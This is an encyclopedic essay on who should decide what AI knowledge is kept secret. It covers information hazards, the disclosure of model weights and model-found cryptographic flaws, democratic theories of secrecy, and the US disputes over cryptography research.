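# Who should decide what AI knowledge stays secret: companies, states and democratic publics

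## What can be kept secret about AI, and by whom?

Secrecy in artificial intelligence (AI) is the deliberate withholding of knowledge about AI systems or knowledge gained by using them. Companies withhold it to protect their business, and both companies and governments withhold it because they fear what others would do with it. Much of the disputed knowledge originates in the few firms that build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. These firms include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. People disagree about whether the firms, governments, or the public through its laws should decide what stays secret.

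Openness is the older custom in AI, which grew up as an academic field. Researchers published their papers at conferences, and colleagues expected them to post the software as well. Shevlane's dissertation *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which draws on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community, treats this custom as one "knowledge-control regime" among many. The term comes from Stephen Hilgartner's work on the Human Genome Project and covers any arrangement that assigns rights and duties over knowledge, such as patents, military classification or a therapist's duty of confidence. Under open publication, nobody owns the ideas in a paper, and its authors can demand a citation but cannot stop anyone from using the work. Shevlane studies how such regimes operate but does not address who ought to run them.

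The large developers have moved away from that custom. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies out of 100 for how much they disclose, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Some of the fall may come from a new set of questions and a different group of companies, but some of it comes from firms that stopped publishing information they had published before. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy used for its model, but in 2025 it disclosed neither.

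### Information hazards

Apart from commercial advantage, the usual reason for withholding information is that true information can do harm. Bostrom (2011) named this risk in *Information Hazards* and sorted it into types. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. The thought that fission could power a bomb may be all that a capable team needs, and demonstrating that something is possible can be enough to set a rival to work. An attention hazard arises even when everything is already public, because an attacker has to search a huge number of possible ways to do harm, and pointing out the most effective ones shortens the search.

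These types call for different kinds of secrecy. Locking up a file deals with a data hazard but does little about an idea hazard if the press release gives the idea away. With an attention hazard, secrecy itself can be the problem, because an adversary who notices an attempt to hide something may conclude that it is worth having. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

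Bostrom's list also includes the intellectual property hazard, the risk that a competitor obtains a firm's knowledge and weakens its position. Outsiders have trouble telling whether a company is hiding a training technique because it is dangerous or because it is lucrative, since the company behaves the same way in either case and may well have both motives. Bostrom does not try to weigh the harms of information against its benefits, but he notes that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to do nothing.

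### Five kinds of AI knowledge

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever has them can run and alter the model. The developer holds them first, after spending perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), publishing them is irreversible, because a hosting site can take its copy down but other copies survive, and their owners can strip out the safeguards. Victims of misuse may live anywhere, which is why *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the matter as a shared international interest. Withholding weights also harms people, including researchers and small firms that cannot afford to train such models themselves and speakers of minority languages, who may depend on somebody adapting an open one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the best open models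 less than a year behind the best closed ones, so keeping weights private mostly delays the spread of a given level of ability.

A training method is harder to keep secret, because employees can carry it out in their heads. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, guesses that thousands or tens of thousands of people are able to advance the frontier. He also cites an estimate that about half of the innovations behind two well-known models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took the computing power of fewer than eight high-end AI chips to develop. A cluster that small is practically undetectable, so others could independently rediscover a secret method at any time. But many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, and finding out which ones still work takes far more chips. Publishing a method gives away the inventor's lead and, for those who share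 Scher's fear of superintelligent AI, brings a danger to everyone closer. Secrecy prevents outside scientists from checking the work, and writers and artists from learning whether a company trained on theirs. Wan and colleagues found companies most opaque about training data and computing power.

Developers also learn what a model can do, usually by testing it before release. Publishing these findings creates an attention hazard, because attackers and rival states learn what is now possible, but withholding them leaves hospitals, banks and regulators unprepared for a change the developer has already seen. According to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*, security researchers found nearly 3,000 unpublished Anthropic files in an unsecured store in March 2026. The files included a draft announcement of a new model and internal comparisons of its abilities.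 Anthropic then had to confirm that the model existed. Until that week, the model had been close to what scholars call a deep secret, one that outsiders don't know exists.

Outside evaluators can narrow this gap, but only as far as their contracts allow. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) sets out what they might publish after working inside a company. A minimal report would disclose only that a review took place, its purpose and its dates. A fuller report would give the main findings, the limits on the evaluators' access and any disagreement with the developer. Even then, the developer could keep a right to block the findings, as long as the public learned that the review had happened.

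The fourth kind is newer and consists of findings that a model itself has produced, such as a flaw in a program or a mathematical attack on a cipher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, describes an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for an American standard. The model needed about 60 hours and $100,000 worth of computing to find the attack. The attack cut the expected work of recovering a secret key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. HAWK was not yet in use, so the attack put no one at risk, and the disclosure went smoothly. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June, gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners, and then published the attack in full.

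If HAWK had been in use, the choice between publishing the attack and keeping it secret would have been much harder. Publishing an attack on a system in use harms everyone who relies on it until somebody repairs it, but secrecy harms the same people if a criminal or a foreign intelligence service also finds the flaw or already has. The developer is not always the first to find it, since a paying customer may put the same question to the same model. Anthropic left open what a researcher should do with an attack that has immediate effects, and said the answer would need input from academia, government and industry.

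Companies also keep records of break-ins, misbehaving models and failed safeguards. Publishing such a record mostly harms the company's reputation and its position in court, although a record that describes an unrepaired hole can endanger others. Keeping it secret harms users, and other developers who later make the same mistake. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the lack of incident reporting as one reason why it is difficult to judge how well the industry's safety practices work. Some information does become public. According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026), OpenAI admitted in August 2026 that it could have reacted sooner to prevent a hack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards,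 which can include only what someone has disclosed. Its entry *Anthropic's Claude AI Uncovers Cryptographic Vulnerabilities, Raising Security Concerns* (2026) lists the July findings as a hazard, though they had harmed no one.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) draws a comparison with drug companies, which do not publish how they synthesise a drug but do publish trial protocols and data on adverse events. Weights and training methods are like the synthesis route. Failure records are like the data on adverse events, and of the five they have the weakest case for secrecy. Findings fit neither side of the comparison, because evidence that a cipher is broken, for example, often shows how to break it.

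### The means of withholding

The simplest way to keep AI knowledge secret is not to publish it, which requires no law or announcement. Trade secret law lets a firm that takes reasonable care to guard valuable information sue those who steal or leak it, but not a rival who discovers it independently. Bostrom lists common tools for protecting secrets, including non-disclosure agreements, physical security and pay schemes that discourage staff from leaving.

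A company can also let people use a model while keeping the weights on its own machines, as most commercial providers do. Staged release restricts access further by opening the model in steps, starting with chosen users. When OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it would soon release its Astra model, it limited the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). For other users, the model is built to refuse certain questions, which keeps specific answers secret. Such refusals are sometimes mistaken, and OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might flag legitimate work and slow or stop it. Refusals also depend on keeping the weights private, because anyone who can download a model can train it to stop refusing.

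Two further methods are available only to states. An export control requires a government licence before anyone passes listed goods, software or knowledge to foreigners. Classification marks information as an official secret and restricts it to people the state has cleared. In practice, holders of AI knowledge combine several methods. Anthropic (2026) announced jointly with OpenAI in December that the two companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They restricted access to the findings, kept their methods unpublished and strengthened the safeguards in their models.

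All of this keeps knowledge from the public more reliably than from a capable thief. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but it cited research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. If a foreign intelligence service copies a secret that the company's own customers have never heard of, secrecy has kept the public uninformed without preventing the theft.

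Researchers can restrict access to their work without keeping it entirely secret. Navaie proposes four levels of disclosure for safety research: full publication; publication with the dangerous parts removed; access for vetted outsiders; and delayed release, in which the researchers announce at once that they are withholding something and why. At every level, the public can learn that any restriction exists.

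### Four powers in one decision

Deciding what stays secret involves four powers: writing the rule on what may be withheld, applying it to a particular case, reviewing that decision, and ending the secrecy. The same person or institution need not hold all four.

Navaie's procedure for research papers shows one way of dividing them. The code sets the rule that anyone who wants to restrict a result must state who could misuse it and how, how much harm is plausible, whether a milder measure would be enough, which level of the ladder applies, and when the restriction will be reconsidered, so that it doesn't last by default. A committee, which must include a reviewer with no tie to the study, applies the rule, and its members sign a public log. If someone objects, a second committee reviews the case, and at least half of its members must be new to it. The procedure is a proposal without legal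 force, and the study's lead researcher sits on the first committee, but it turns what Navaie calls "informal discretion" into a decision that outsiders can contest.

When a state is involved, these powers may be divided between it and the company. Suppose a company's model finds a flaw in the software that runs water pumps in a dozen countries. Under a policy the company wrote itself, it tells only the manufacturer and the government about such flaws. For the first few days it holds all four powers. Then the ministry responsible for water asks it to stay quiet until the utilities have installed a repair. If this is only a request, the company still applies the rule and can refuse. If a statute lets the ministry give orders, the ministry applies a rule that the legislature wrote. The statute might also give the ministry the right to see such findings before anyone else outside the company,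 in which case the company would not have held all four powers alone even in those first few days.

A year later, the utilities at home have repaired their pumps, but many abroad have not, and the country's intelligence service has begun to find the flaw useful. The company now wants to publish the flaw, but the ministry wants to keep it secret. If the legislature put a twelve-month limit in the statute, the secrecy ends now, even though the legislature knew nothing about this flaw when it set the limit. Otherwise, the ministry can keep the secret as long as it likes. A parliamentary committee could review the matter behind closed doors, but only if someone tells the committee about it. A court could review it if a foreign utility sued, but the utility cannot sue over a flaw it has never heard of. Then a student in another country, who has no authority over the secret, finds the same flaw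 and ends the secrecy by posting it online.

### Companies, governments and publics

Companies, governments and the democratic public compete for these powers. A company has the knowledge first and generally understands it best. The government, meaning the executive, including its ministries and agencies, can compel others and knows things about foreign threats that no company does. The democratic public acts through legislatures, courts and public principles, which are rules on what may be withheld that are published, open to debate and binding on whoever decides. Discretion is the opposite of a public principle because it lets someone decide case by case without such a rule. A company can keep a secret because it possesses the knowledge, and a state can because it has police and prisons, but neither kind of power confers legitimacy, the right to decide for others.

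Even in a democracy, the government's decision to keep something secret may not be the public's, because the executive can act in the public's name in ways that voters never see. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, compared the dealings between the US National Security Agency and AI companies over encryption to "a secret regulatory regime". Voters had elected the administration, but they could not have read or objected to the rules of a secret regime. The public cannot apply a rule to a particular secret, because showing the secret to the whole electorate would reveal it. It can, however, write the rule beforehand, set the date on which secrecy ends, and appoint people to inspect the secrets in the meantime.

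## When is secrecy compatible with democratic authority?

When a public sets the rules for secrecy in advance, it approves decisions it will never see. Sagar pointed out in *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* (2007) that citizens normally control officials through elections, public opinion and open debate, all of which require information. He cites Alberto Gonzales, a US attorney general, who said that warrantless surveillance had helped protect the country from terrorist attacks but that he could give no examples because the programme was secret. Citizens therefore had no evidence by which to judge his claim. Philosophers and legal scholars have proposed several conditions under which such a secret could still have democratic authority. They wrote mostly about governments, but a company also makes a decision for others when it hides a flaw in their water pumps.

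### Could the policy survive an announcement?

Immanuel Kant proposed the best-known test in an appendix to *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He held that an action affecting the rights of others is wrong if its maxim, the principle on which the person acts, is incompatible with publicity. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If announcing a maxim would defeat its purpose, that is because everyone would oppose it.
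2. Everyone would oppose it only because it threatens everyone with injustice.
3. So a maxim that an announcement would defeat is unjust.

One of Kant's examples is a large state that wants to annex a small neighbour because the neighbour's land cuts its territory in two. If the large state announced this principle, other small states would unite against it, rival powers would compete for the land, and the plan would fail. Kant took that as a sign that the plan was illegitimate.

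The test allows secret acts, since only the maxim behind them has to be fit to announce. It can show that a maxim is unjust but not that it is just, because, as Kant noted, someone with decidedly superior power has no need to hide his plans. A despot, for example, can announce that he will execute all rebels and lose nothing by it.

The first premise is false as it stands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) gives the example of police who plan a surprise raid on the mafia. If they announced the date, the mafiosi would hide and the raid would fail, but the raid isn't unjust, because only criminals avoiding arrest would frustrate it. David Luban, who examined Kant's test in *The Publicity Principle* (1996), suggested revising it so that failure after an announcement is a sign of injustice only if whatever causes the failure rests at least partly on morally justifiable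 grounds.

Luban's version helps with the flaw in the water pumps. If a company announced that it was hiding this particular flaw, criminals would look for it, but they would have no moral ground for exploiting it. If the company announced that it hid flaws whenever disclosure might lower its share price, customers would leave, and with good reason. A harder case is an intelligence service that wants to leave foreign pumps unrepaired so that it can use the flaw itself. Foreign utilities that heard of this policy would defeat it by searching for the flaw and fixing it. Because they would be protecting their own water supply, their response counts against the policy on Luban's version, even if most voters at home approve of it.

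So a policy that would fail if announced is not unjust for that reason alone. Luban's repair doesn't solve a second problem with Kant's test. Kant gave no rule for how general a maxim should be. "We will raid the warehouse on Tuesday" fails the test, but "police may keep the dates of raids secret" passes, and both cover the same raid. The test forbids nearly all secrecy if maxims must be very specific, and almost nothing if they can be very general. Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, thought that some acts are right only if they stay secret, and that this opinion should itself be kept fairly secret. Even his view could pass if it were put as "any means are acceptable if they serve the general happiness", which doesn't mention secrecy and can be stated publicly.

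Kant's test is also a thought experiment, so the person who wants the secret can carry it out alone and decide it in his own favour. Luban thought the best way to get policies that could withstand publicity was to make it more likely that they would become public.

### Deciding in public to keep secrets

The political theorist Dennis Thompson moved the test from a thought experiment to actual politics. In *Democratic Secrecy*, published in 1999 and reprinted in 2004, he argues that most writing on government secrecy concentrates on laws and abuses and neglects the underlying democratic values. At the time, American officials were creating more than three and a half million new secrets a year, and until recently even the criteria for classifying them had been secret.

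Thompson argues that the conflict between secrecy and accountability "arises within the idea of the democratic process itself". Citizens want some policies that work only if the details stay hidden, but they also want to hold officials to account for those policies. Revealing the details makes the policy fail, yet citizens can't judge it without them. His solution is publicity at a second level, where citizens debate whether officials should keep secrets of that kind without learning the secrets themselves. An earlier book by Amy Gutmann and Thompson, *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996), set out the conditions for such secrecy. Officials may hide the details of a policy, but not the policy itself or the fact that they are hiding something. Citizens can approve the policy beforehand and review the details afterwards.

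According to *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018), Thompson offered a second justification, that secrecy is acceptable where it is necessary. This justification is much weaker than the first. Dorota Mokrosinska, in *Necessary but Illegitimate*, argues that necessity does not turn secrecy into an exercise of democratic authority. A company that keeps an attack on a widely used cipher secret may well be preventing great harm, but it doesn't follow that the company had the right to choose for everyone who relies on the cipher.

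The public decision also faces Kant's problem of generality. A legislature could openly vote to let officials withhold "harmful information", which would leave them free to hide whatever they like. Thompson's solution works only if the rule is narrow enough that voters know roughly what they are giving up.

### Secrets nobody knows to ask about

*Deep Secrecy* (Pozen, 2010) explains why it matters so much whether people know that a secret exists. It builds on a distinction by the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele. A secret is shallow if outsiders know it exists but not what it contains, and deep if they don't know it exists. For example, an employee who knows that her boss held a closed meeting about her work can ask what happened there, but she can't ask if she doesn't know about the meeting.

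With governments the difference is one of degree, and Pozen measures it by how many people know, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and when they learn it. His example is a plot by the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) to assassinate a foreign prime minister. If only the agency's leaders and a few White House officials know, everyone who knows has similar training and loyalties. Telling a few Justice Department lawyers changes the situation, even though the public still knows nothing, because the lawyers' job is to enforce the law and assassination is illegal.

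Pozen thinks democratic consent can cover shallow secrets. Voters first decide what kinds of secrets officials may keep, officials then keep them, and voters later judge the results. With deep secrets, voters may never get to judge the results. An official who believes the public would have agreed to a deep secret can't check this without making the secret shallower. Pozen also rejects a general authorisation of deep secrets, comparing it to a vote to give up the right to vote. Officials can then defend a deep secret only as a lesser evil in an emergency.

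His remedy is to make officials report what types of secret activity they have undertaken, why, and under what legal authority, without revealing the content. Freedom of information requests don't serve this purpose because the person asking has to describe the records she wants, and lawsuits have the same problem.

Safely revealing that a secret exists is harder with scientific discoveries than with secret prisons or spy budgets. When Anthropic and OpenAI announced their cryptographic findings in December 2026, they turned a deep secret into a shallow one, but they also created an idea hazard by telling every capable attacker that there was something to find. Pozen concedes that small disclosures can help an adversary piece together the rest. But a developer could report once a year that it had withheld, say, nine findings about software in use, which would help an attacker very little.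 The public would know about the practice and could ask whether nine was too many.

American agencies already do something similar when they refuse to confirm or deny that a document exists, which is known as a Glomar response. The individual secret may be deep, but the public knows that agencies respond this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as defensible as long as the permitted grounds are open to public debate and there are procedural checks. However, the legal scholar Jenny-Brooke Condon points out that shallow secrets can conceal illegal acts. The public then knows that the government is hiding something but can't find out that it broke the law.

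### Who oversees the overseers?

Under Gutmann and Thompson's conditions, officials must give reasons for keeping secrets. Sagar objects that the reasons can reveal too much, and that the executive decides when they would. Officials therefore control the evidence needed to judge their own secrecy. He cites repeated failed attempts to learn the total budget of the American intelligence agencies. William Colby, a former head of the CIA, had told Congress that publishing even one figure would start a debate about why it rose or fell, and that the debate would soon turn to the details. Colby's warning now looks overstated. In 2007, the year of Sagar's article, Congress passed a law requiring publication of the total, yet the government still classifies most of the breakdown. Executives do exaggerate the danger of giving reasons, but a legislature can sometimes overrule them.

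An alternative is to let judges or a legislative committee see the secrets on the public's behalf. Sagar points out that, in practice, most members of the Senate's intelligence committee learned about the warrantless wiretapping from the news, and American courts usually defer to intelligence chiefs, who are supposed to see "the whole picture". Better laws might fix both problems. His main objection is that a committee is safer than a single official chiefly because any member can go to the public if the others misbehave, and members of a secret committee are not allowed to do that. They have to settle disagreements by some rule such as a majority vote. Since the majority could cover up for a president of its own party or use what it knows to damage one from the other party, citizens would need someone to watch the committee.

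Sagar (2013), writing about his book *Secrets and Leaks*, argues that appointing independent experts doesn't solve the problem either. As outsiders, the experts would lack the political knowledge needed to tell whether a president is hiding a crime or just keeping a delicate negotiation from a talkative committee member. They would also have no neutral way to weigh secrecy against participation. Because their rulings would matter so much, politicians would try to control the panel, and citizens would be unable to tell if they had succeeded. Sagar's evidence is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret. When Edward Snowden revealed surveillance operations that the court had approved, the public came to suspect the court as well as the agency that ran them.

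Sagar is right that secret oversight can't give citizens good reason to trust it, but it may still reduce abuse. Pozen's Justice Department lawyers also work in secret, yet their involvement means that anyone planning an abuse has to win over people with different duties. An abuse that needs the cooperation of two institutions is harder to arrange than one that needs only a single agency, though outsiders can't measure how much harder. Sagar himself allows that such oversight may sometimes work, and says part of the problem is that citizens won't know when.

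His objection also applies to AI companies, because outside evaluators mostly see what the developer shows them. But someone else can rediscover a flaw in a cipher or a pump, unlike the contents of a diplomatic cable, so a company or ministry that knows of a flaw can never be sure of keeping it secret. Even after a flaw is rediscovered, nobody can establish without dated records how long the company or ministry had known about it, or what they did in the meantime.

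Doubt about secret decisions will persist under any arrangement, so much depends on who bears the burden of proof. In an earlier book, the philosopher Sissela Bok treated lying as wrong unless something justified it, but in *Secrets* (1982) she did not take the same view of secrecy. Kirkus Reviews quotes her as writing that secret practices "protect the liberty of some while impairing that of others". She starts by presuming that people should have partial control over what others learn about their personal lives, and that any control over secrecy that is legitimate for some should be legitimate for all, unless there are special considerations.

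The first presumption does not cover model weights, cipher attacks or ministry files, because they are not anyone's personal life, so their holders have to argue for each kind of secret. Under the second, a company that wants to withhold findings on its own judgment must grant the same right to every competitor, including those it considers reckless, or explain why it should be an exception. For governments, the economist Joseph Stiglitz goes further than Bok and argues for a strong presumption of openness. In a 2010 law article quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, Eric Lane, Frederick Schwarz and Emily Berman say that a risk of significant harm to the nation, rather than to the political prospects of those in office, should be enough to overcome such a presumption.

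### Ownership, competence and equal say

With a burden of proof, the holder of a secret must give reasons for keeping it, but somebody still has to judge those reasons. Companies, governments and publics can each claim that role on different grounds.

The natural argument for letting companies decide is ownership. A developer paid to produce the knowledge, and people may generally decide what to do with what they have made, so the developer may decide who learns it. This is a reasonable argument for keeping a training method from competitors who want it for free. It is much weaker for a flaw in somebody else's pump. A surveyor who finds a crack in a dam may own his report, but that gives him no right to keep it to himself when the people living below the dam could drown. The company also can't own the flaw itself, which someone else may soon find.

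Officials have sometimes claimed that governments own their information the way others own intellectual property. Pozen rejects the comparison because intellectual property exists to respect persons and to encourage competition and creative work, and because a government's affairs belong to the people it governs.

A better argument for letting companies or governments decide what stays secret is their competence. Joseph Raz gave this argument its best-known form, the service conception of authority, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Roughly, someone has authority over you if following their directives would help you act on the reasons you already have better than relying on your own judgment would. A patient does well to follow a pharmacist's instructions about a dose, because the pharmacist knows more about the drug and the patient already wants to get well. By this standard, a developer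 might have authority on what its model can do, and an intelligence agency might have authority on which foreign states would exploit it.

Their expertise covers only part of the decision. Pozen imagines a public health agency that detects a new virus and has to choose between warning people early, at the risk of panic, and waiting. The agency is the best judge of how the virus will spread, but it has no special skill in deciding how much panic an early warning is worth. If it tells nobody, it makes that decision alone. Raz's idea is also hard to apply to secrets at all, because his authorities issue directives that people can follow, and a company that withholds a finding tells the people at risk nothing.

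The ministry's authority has another limit. Raz asks whether a party does better by trusting an authority, and the answer can differ for each party. A domestic utility, which gets the repair first, may do better by trusting the ministry. A foreign utility does worse if the ministry deliberately leaves its pumps vulnerable, so the ministry's competence gives it no authority over that utility.

The public's claim to decide what stays secret rests on the idea that people should have an equal say. In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), Thomas Christiano argues that people disagree about justice and that everyone's judgment is biased towards their own interests and experience. Letting one person's judgment count for more therefore treats the others as inferiors. He concludes that collective decisions should be made through a procedure in which people can see that they count as equals. Philip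 Kitcher has applied related ideas to choosing which scientific research to pursue.

*The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* makes a similar argument about secrecy. People may agree that citizens need information to act as citizens, but disagree about whether this includes intelligence files. If an equal say in lawmaking is the fair way to settle that disagreement, the legislature decides which information stays secret, and its decision creates both a right to know and a domain of legitimate secrets. The article supports this with a 2013 case, which shows that a law permitting secrets also binds the people who keep them. A Belgrade organisation asked Serbia's intelligence agency for information, and the agency refused to release it even after the country's information commissioner ordered it to. The European Court of Human Rights found against Serbia.

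This makes equal say the best ground for writing the rule, but a poor one for applying it to a particular secret, where competence counts for more. Equal say also extends only to a country's own citizens. If pumps in a dozen countries share the flaw and one country writes the rule, the other eleven publics had no vote on it, and a fair procedure among that country's citizens does nothing to justify the risk to them. Pozen holds that a government owes less disclosure to foreigners than to its own citizens, even when the secret affects the foreigners more. That may be right about the government's duty to explain itself, but it doesn't show that the government may leave foreigners exposed to the risk.

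### Six tests for a secret decision

These arguments suggest six tests for anyone who decides to keep AI knowledge secret, whether a company, a ministry or a court.

Competence is the easiest requirement to justify. Whoever decides has to understand what the knowledge makes possible and who is likely to use it, and different people often have these two kinds of expertise. The virus example adds a requirement that experts tend to overlook: someone other than the technical specialists should help weigh the harms against each other.

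The decider should also have nothing to gain from secrecy. Strictly applied, this would disqualify almost everyone, because companies fear for their reputation and intelligence services like to have flaws they can exploit. A workable test is whether the stated harm would fall on people other than the decider, as Lane, Schwarz and Berman propose, and whether someone without the same stake took part in the decision.

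The test that secrecy must follow a public rule comes from Thompson. *Secret Law* (2018), an article on legal rules that governments hide from the public, lists as one of its principles for reform that the scope of secret law should not be secret. The rule also has to be specific enough for an outsider to say which cases it covers. For example, "unrepaired flaws in software that people are using, until a repair is available" would be specific enough, but "information that could cause harm" would not.

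Whoever decides what stays secret is answerable if they must give reasons to someone who can impose consequences. Given Sagar's objection, that person should have different loyalties from the decider, and the public should at least learn how many secrets there are and what kinds. For example, a company that briefs only the agency hoping to exploit the flaw is hardly answerable to anyone.

Anyone who wants the knowledge released should be able to appeal for a new decision by people who did not make the first one. The users at risk usually won't know about the secret, so the right to appeal has to extend to people who do, such as the employee who found the flaw or the evaluator who saw the report.

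The last test is whether the secrecy has an end date. Jeremy Bentham argued that most secrets can eventually be published without harm, and that publication still does good however late it comes. He made an exception for defence and foreign relations, where he thought hardly any limit could be set. Sagar adds that if officials decide when the harm has passed, a dishonest government can put off the date, and its successors may release or withhold the papers to suit their own party. Fixing the date in advance takes that choice away unless the holder can persuade someone else to extend it. For a software flaw, the natural end date is when users have installed the repair, with a final deadline in case some never do. The holder must also keep the records until the end date, which is of little use if there is nothing left to publish. During the Iran-Contra affair, a scandal under President Reagan,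 officials destroyed incriminating documents.

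## How were earlier disputes over dangerous knowledge settled, and did the secrets hold?

The United States has had three long disputes over who may withhold dangerous knowledge, concerning encryption research, an altered bird flu virus, and flaws that government agencies find in other people's software. Researchers and their universities won most of the argument over encryption. A government board gave advice on the virus and then reversed it. The agencies still decide among themselves whether to disclose the software flaws they find.

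### The campaign against open cryptography

Until the 1970s, governments did most of the advanced work in cryptography, the making and breaking of codes. In the United States, the National Security Agency (NSA) is responsible for reading foreign communications and protecting the government's own. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key cryptography, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a published key but only the holder of the matching private key can read it. According to a declassified NSA history quoted in Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), the agency accepted that they had used no secret material but still regarded the technique as classified.

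In July 1977, Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's papers and was about to hold a symposium with more of them. Meyer warned that publishing such work might break several laws, including the arms export law, which treated encryption as a munition. He gave only his home address, but journalists at *Science* found out that he worked for the NSA. A Senate committee attributed the letter to Meyer's personal initiative, according to Wallerstein's *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982).

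Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal but could not rule out a prosecution. He told Hellman that the university would defend him but could not keep him out of jail if he was convicted. Hellman presented two of his students' papers at the symposium while they stood on stage, because Stanford could more easily justify paying a professor's legal bills. The government took no action. Hellman had earlier tried to avoid a conflict by asking the NSA which topics to stay away from, but its staff would not tell him, so even a researcher willing to comply had no rule to follow.

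A 1951 law allowed the patent office, without a trial, to order an applicant to keep an invention secret. In 1978 it sent such an order to George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin who had designed an encryption device. If he described its principles to anyone except federal agents, he faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The order gave no reasons, no end date and no route of appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. After an outcry in the press, the government withdrew both orders before the end of the year.

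Admiral Bobby Inman, who took over the NSA the same month as Meyer's letter, asked an internal panel what to do. It gave him three choices: do nothing, seek a new law, or persuade researchers to cooperate. Inman first sought a law modelled on the one that controls atomic secrets. According to the NSA history, his bill was "dead on arrival" because Congress wanted to free trade from military restrictions and President Carter's administration wanted to loosen the Pentagon's control. So elected politicians did decide one part of this dispute, by denying the agency the power it wanted.

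Research grants gave the NSA another way to try to restrict work on cryptography. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, had agreed in 1977 to show it proposals on cryptography but refused to accept unexplained objections. In 1980, Inman objected to proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the inventors of RSA, a widely used public-key system. The foundation funded both. Adleman's grant required him to report anything that might need classification and to hold it back for up to 60 days while officials decided. Rivest's university, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objected to these terms and negotiated different ones.

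### A voluntary review and its dissenter

Inman had no law to rely on, so he turned to cooperation. In 1980 the American Council on Education set up the Public Cryptography Study Group, whose nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. The group considered requiring researchers to submit every cryptography paper to the NSA but rejected the idea, partly because its members had no security clearances and felt unable to judge how much secrecy was necessary.

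The group recommended instead that the NSA invite authors to send it their papers when they submitted them to a journal. The agency would reply promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could go to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors and journals could ignore the procedure and the committee's verdicts.

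Davida, a member of the group, cast the only vote against the voluntary scheme. He argued that nobody could cleanly separate basic research from knowledge that applies to real systems, that a voluntary scheme could become compulsory, and that the NSA could cite the group's report as evidence that controls were necessary. The scheme stayed voluntary. By 1982 the agency had reviewed about 46 papers and raised concerns about two, which it settled with the authors. The arrangement lasted about a decade. Inman recalled that it "fell apart" because the uses of cryptography had multiplied.

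According to Wallerstein, the review worked for a while because the field had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and produced fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA also had the expertise to understand those papers, which most agencies lack for most sciences. But the agency worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through, with good reason, since researchers with a major breakthrough had the strongest motive to skip the review. The good record on 46 papers is therefore weak evidence of how the system would have handled a truly dangerous one.

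Inman later judged that the damage had been smaller than he feared, because other countries were slow to adopt the new methods. He also came to think he had worried about the wrong thing, since the NSA had not foreseen that businesses would need strong encryption for their computers. After thieves took part of the designs for the F-35 fighter jet, he said he would now want to know how fast researchers could make good encryption available. The agency's expertise in codes, the best in the country, had not made it a good judge of what the country needed from them. Hellman was not neutral either, and later admitted that he had let his ego decide instead of working out what was right.

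### Weak standards and export rules

The NSA had more success with methods that drew less attention. In the 1970s it advised on the Data Encryption Standard (DES), an IBM-designed cipher that banks came to rely on. The agency wanted to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and the two sides compromised on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of keys an attacker has to try, so the compromise made a brute-force search 256 times easier. In 1979 Inman publicly called the allegation of tampering "totally false". Decades later the NSA's influence weakened another American standard, a method for generating the random numbers behind encryption keys, and Edward Snowden's disclosures exposed this in 2013. Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, says the affair damaged confidence in the government's role in setting standards.

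Export rules were the most ambitious attempt at control. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) explains that the rules covered technical data as well as products, and that officials applied them even to open scientific meetings in the United States, since a foreigner in the audience might learn something. American companies could sell strong encryption at home but usually had to weaken what they sold abroad. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted communications while government agencies held a copy of the keys. The computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in it, and the administration gave up the plan.

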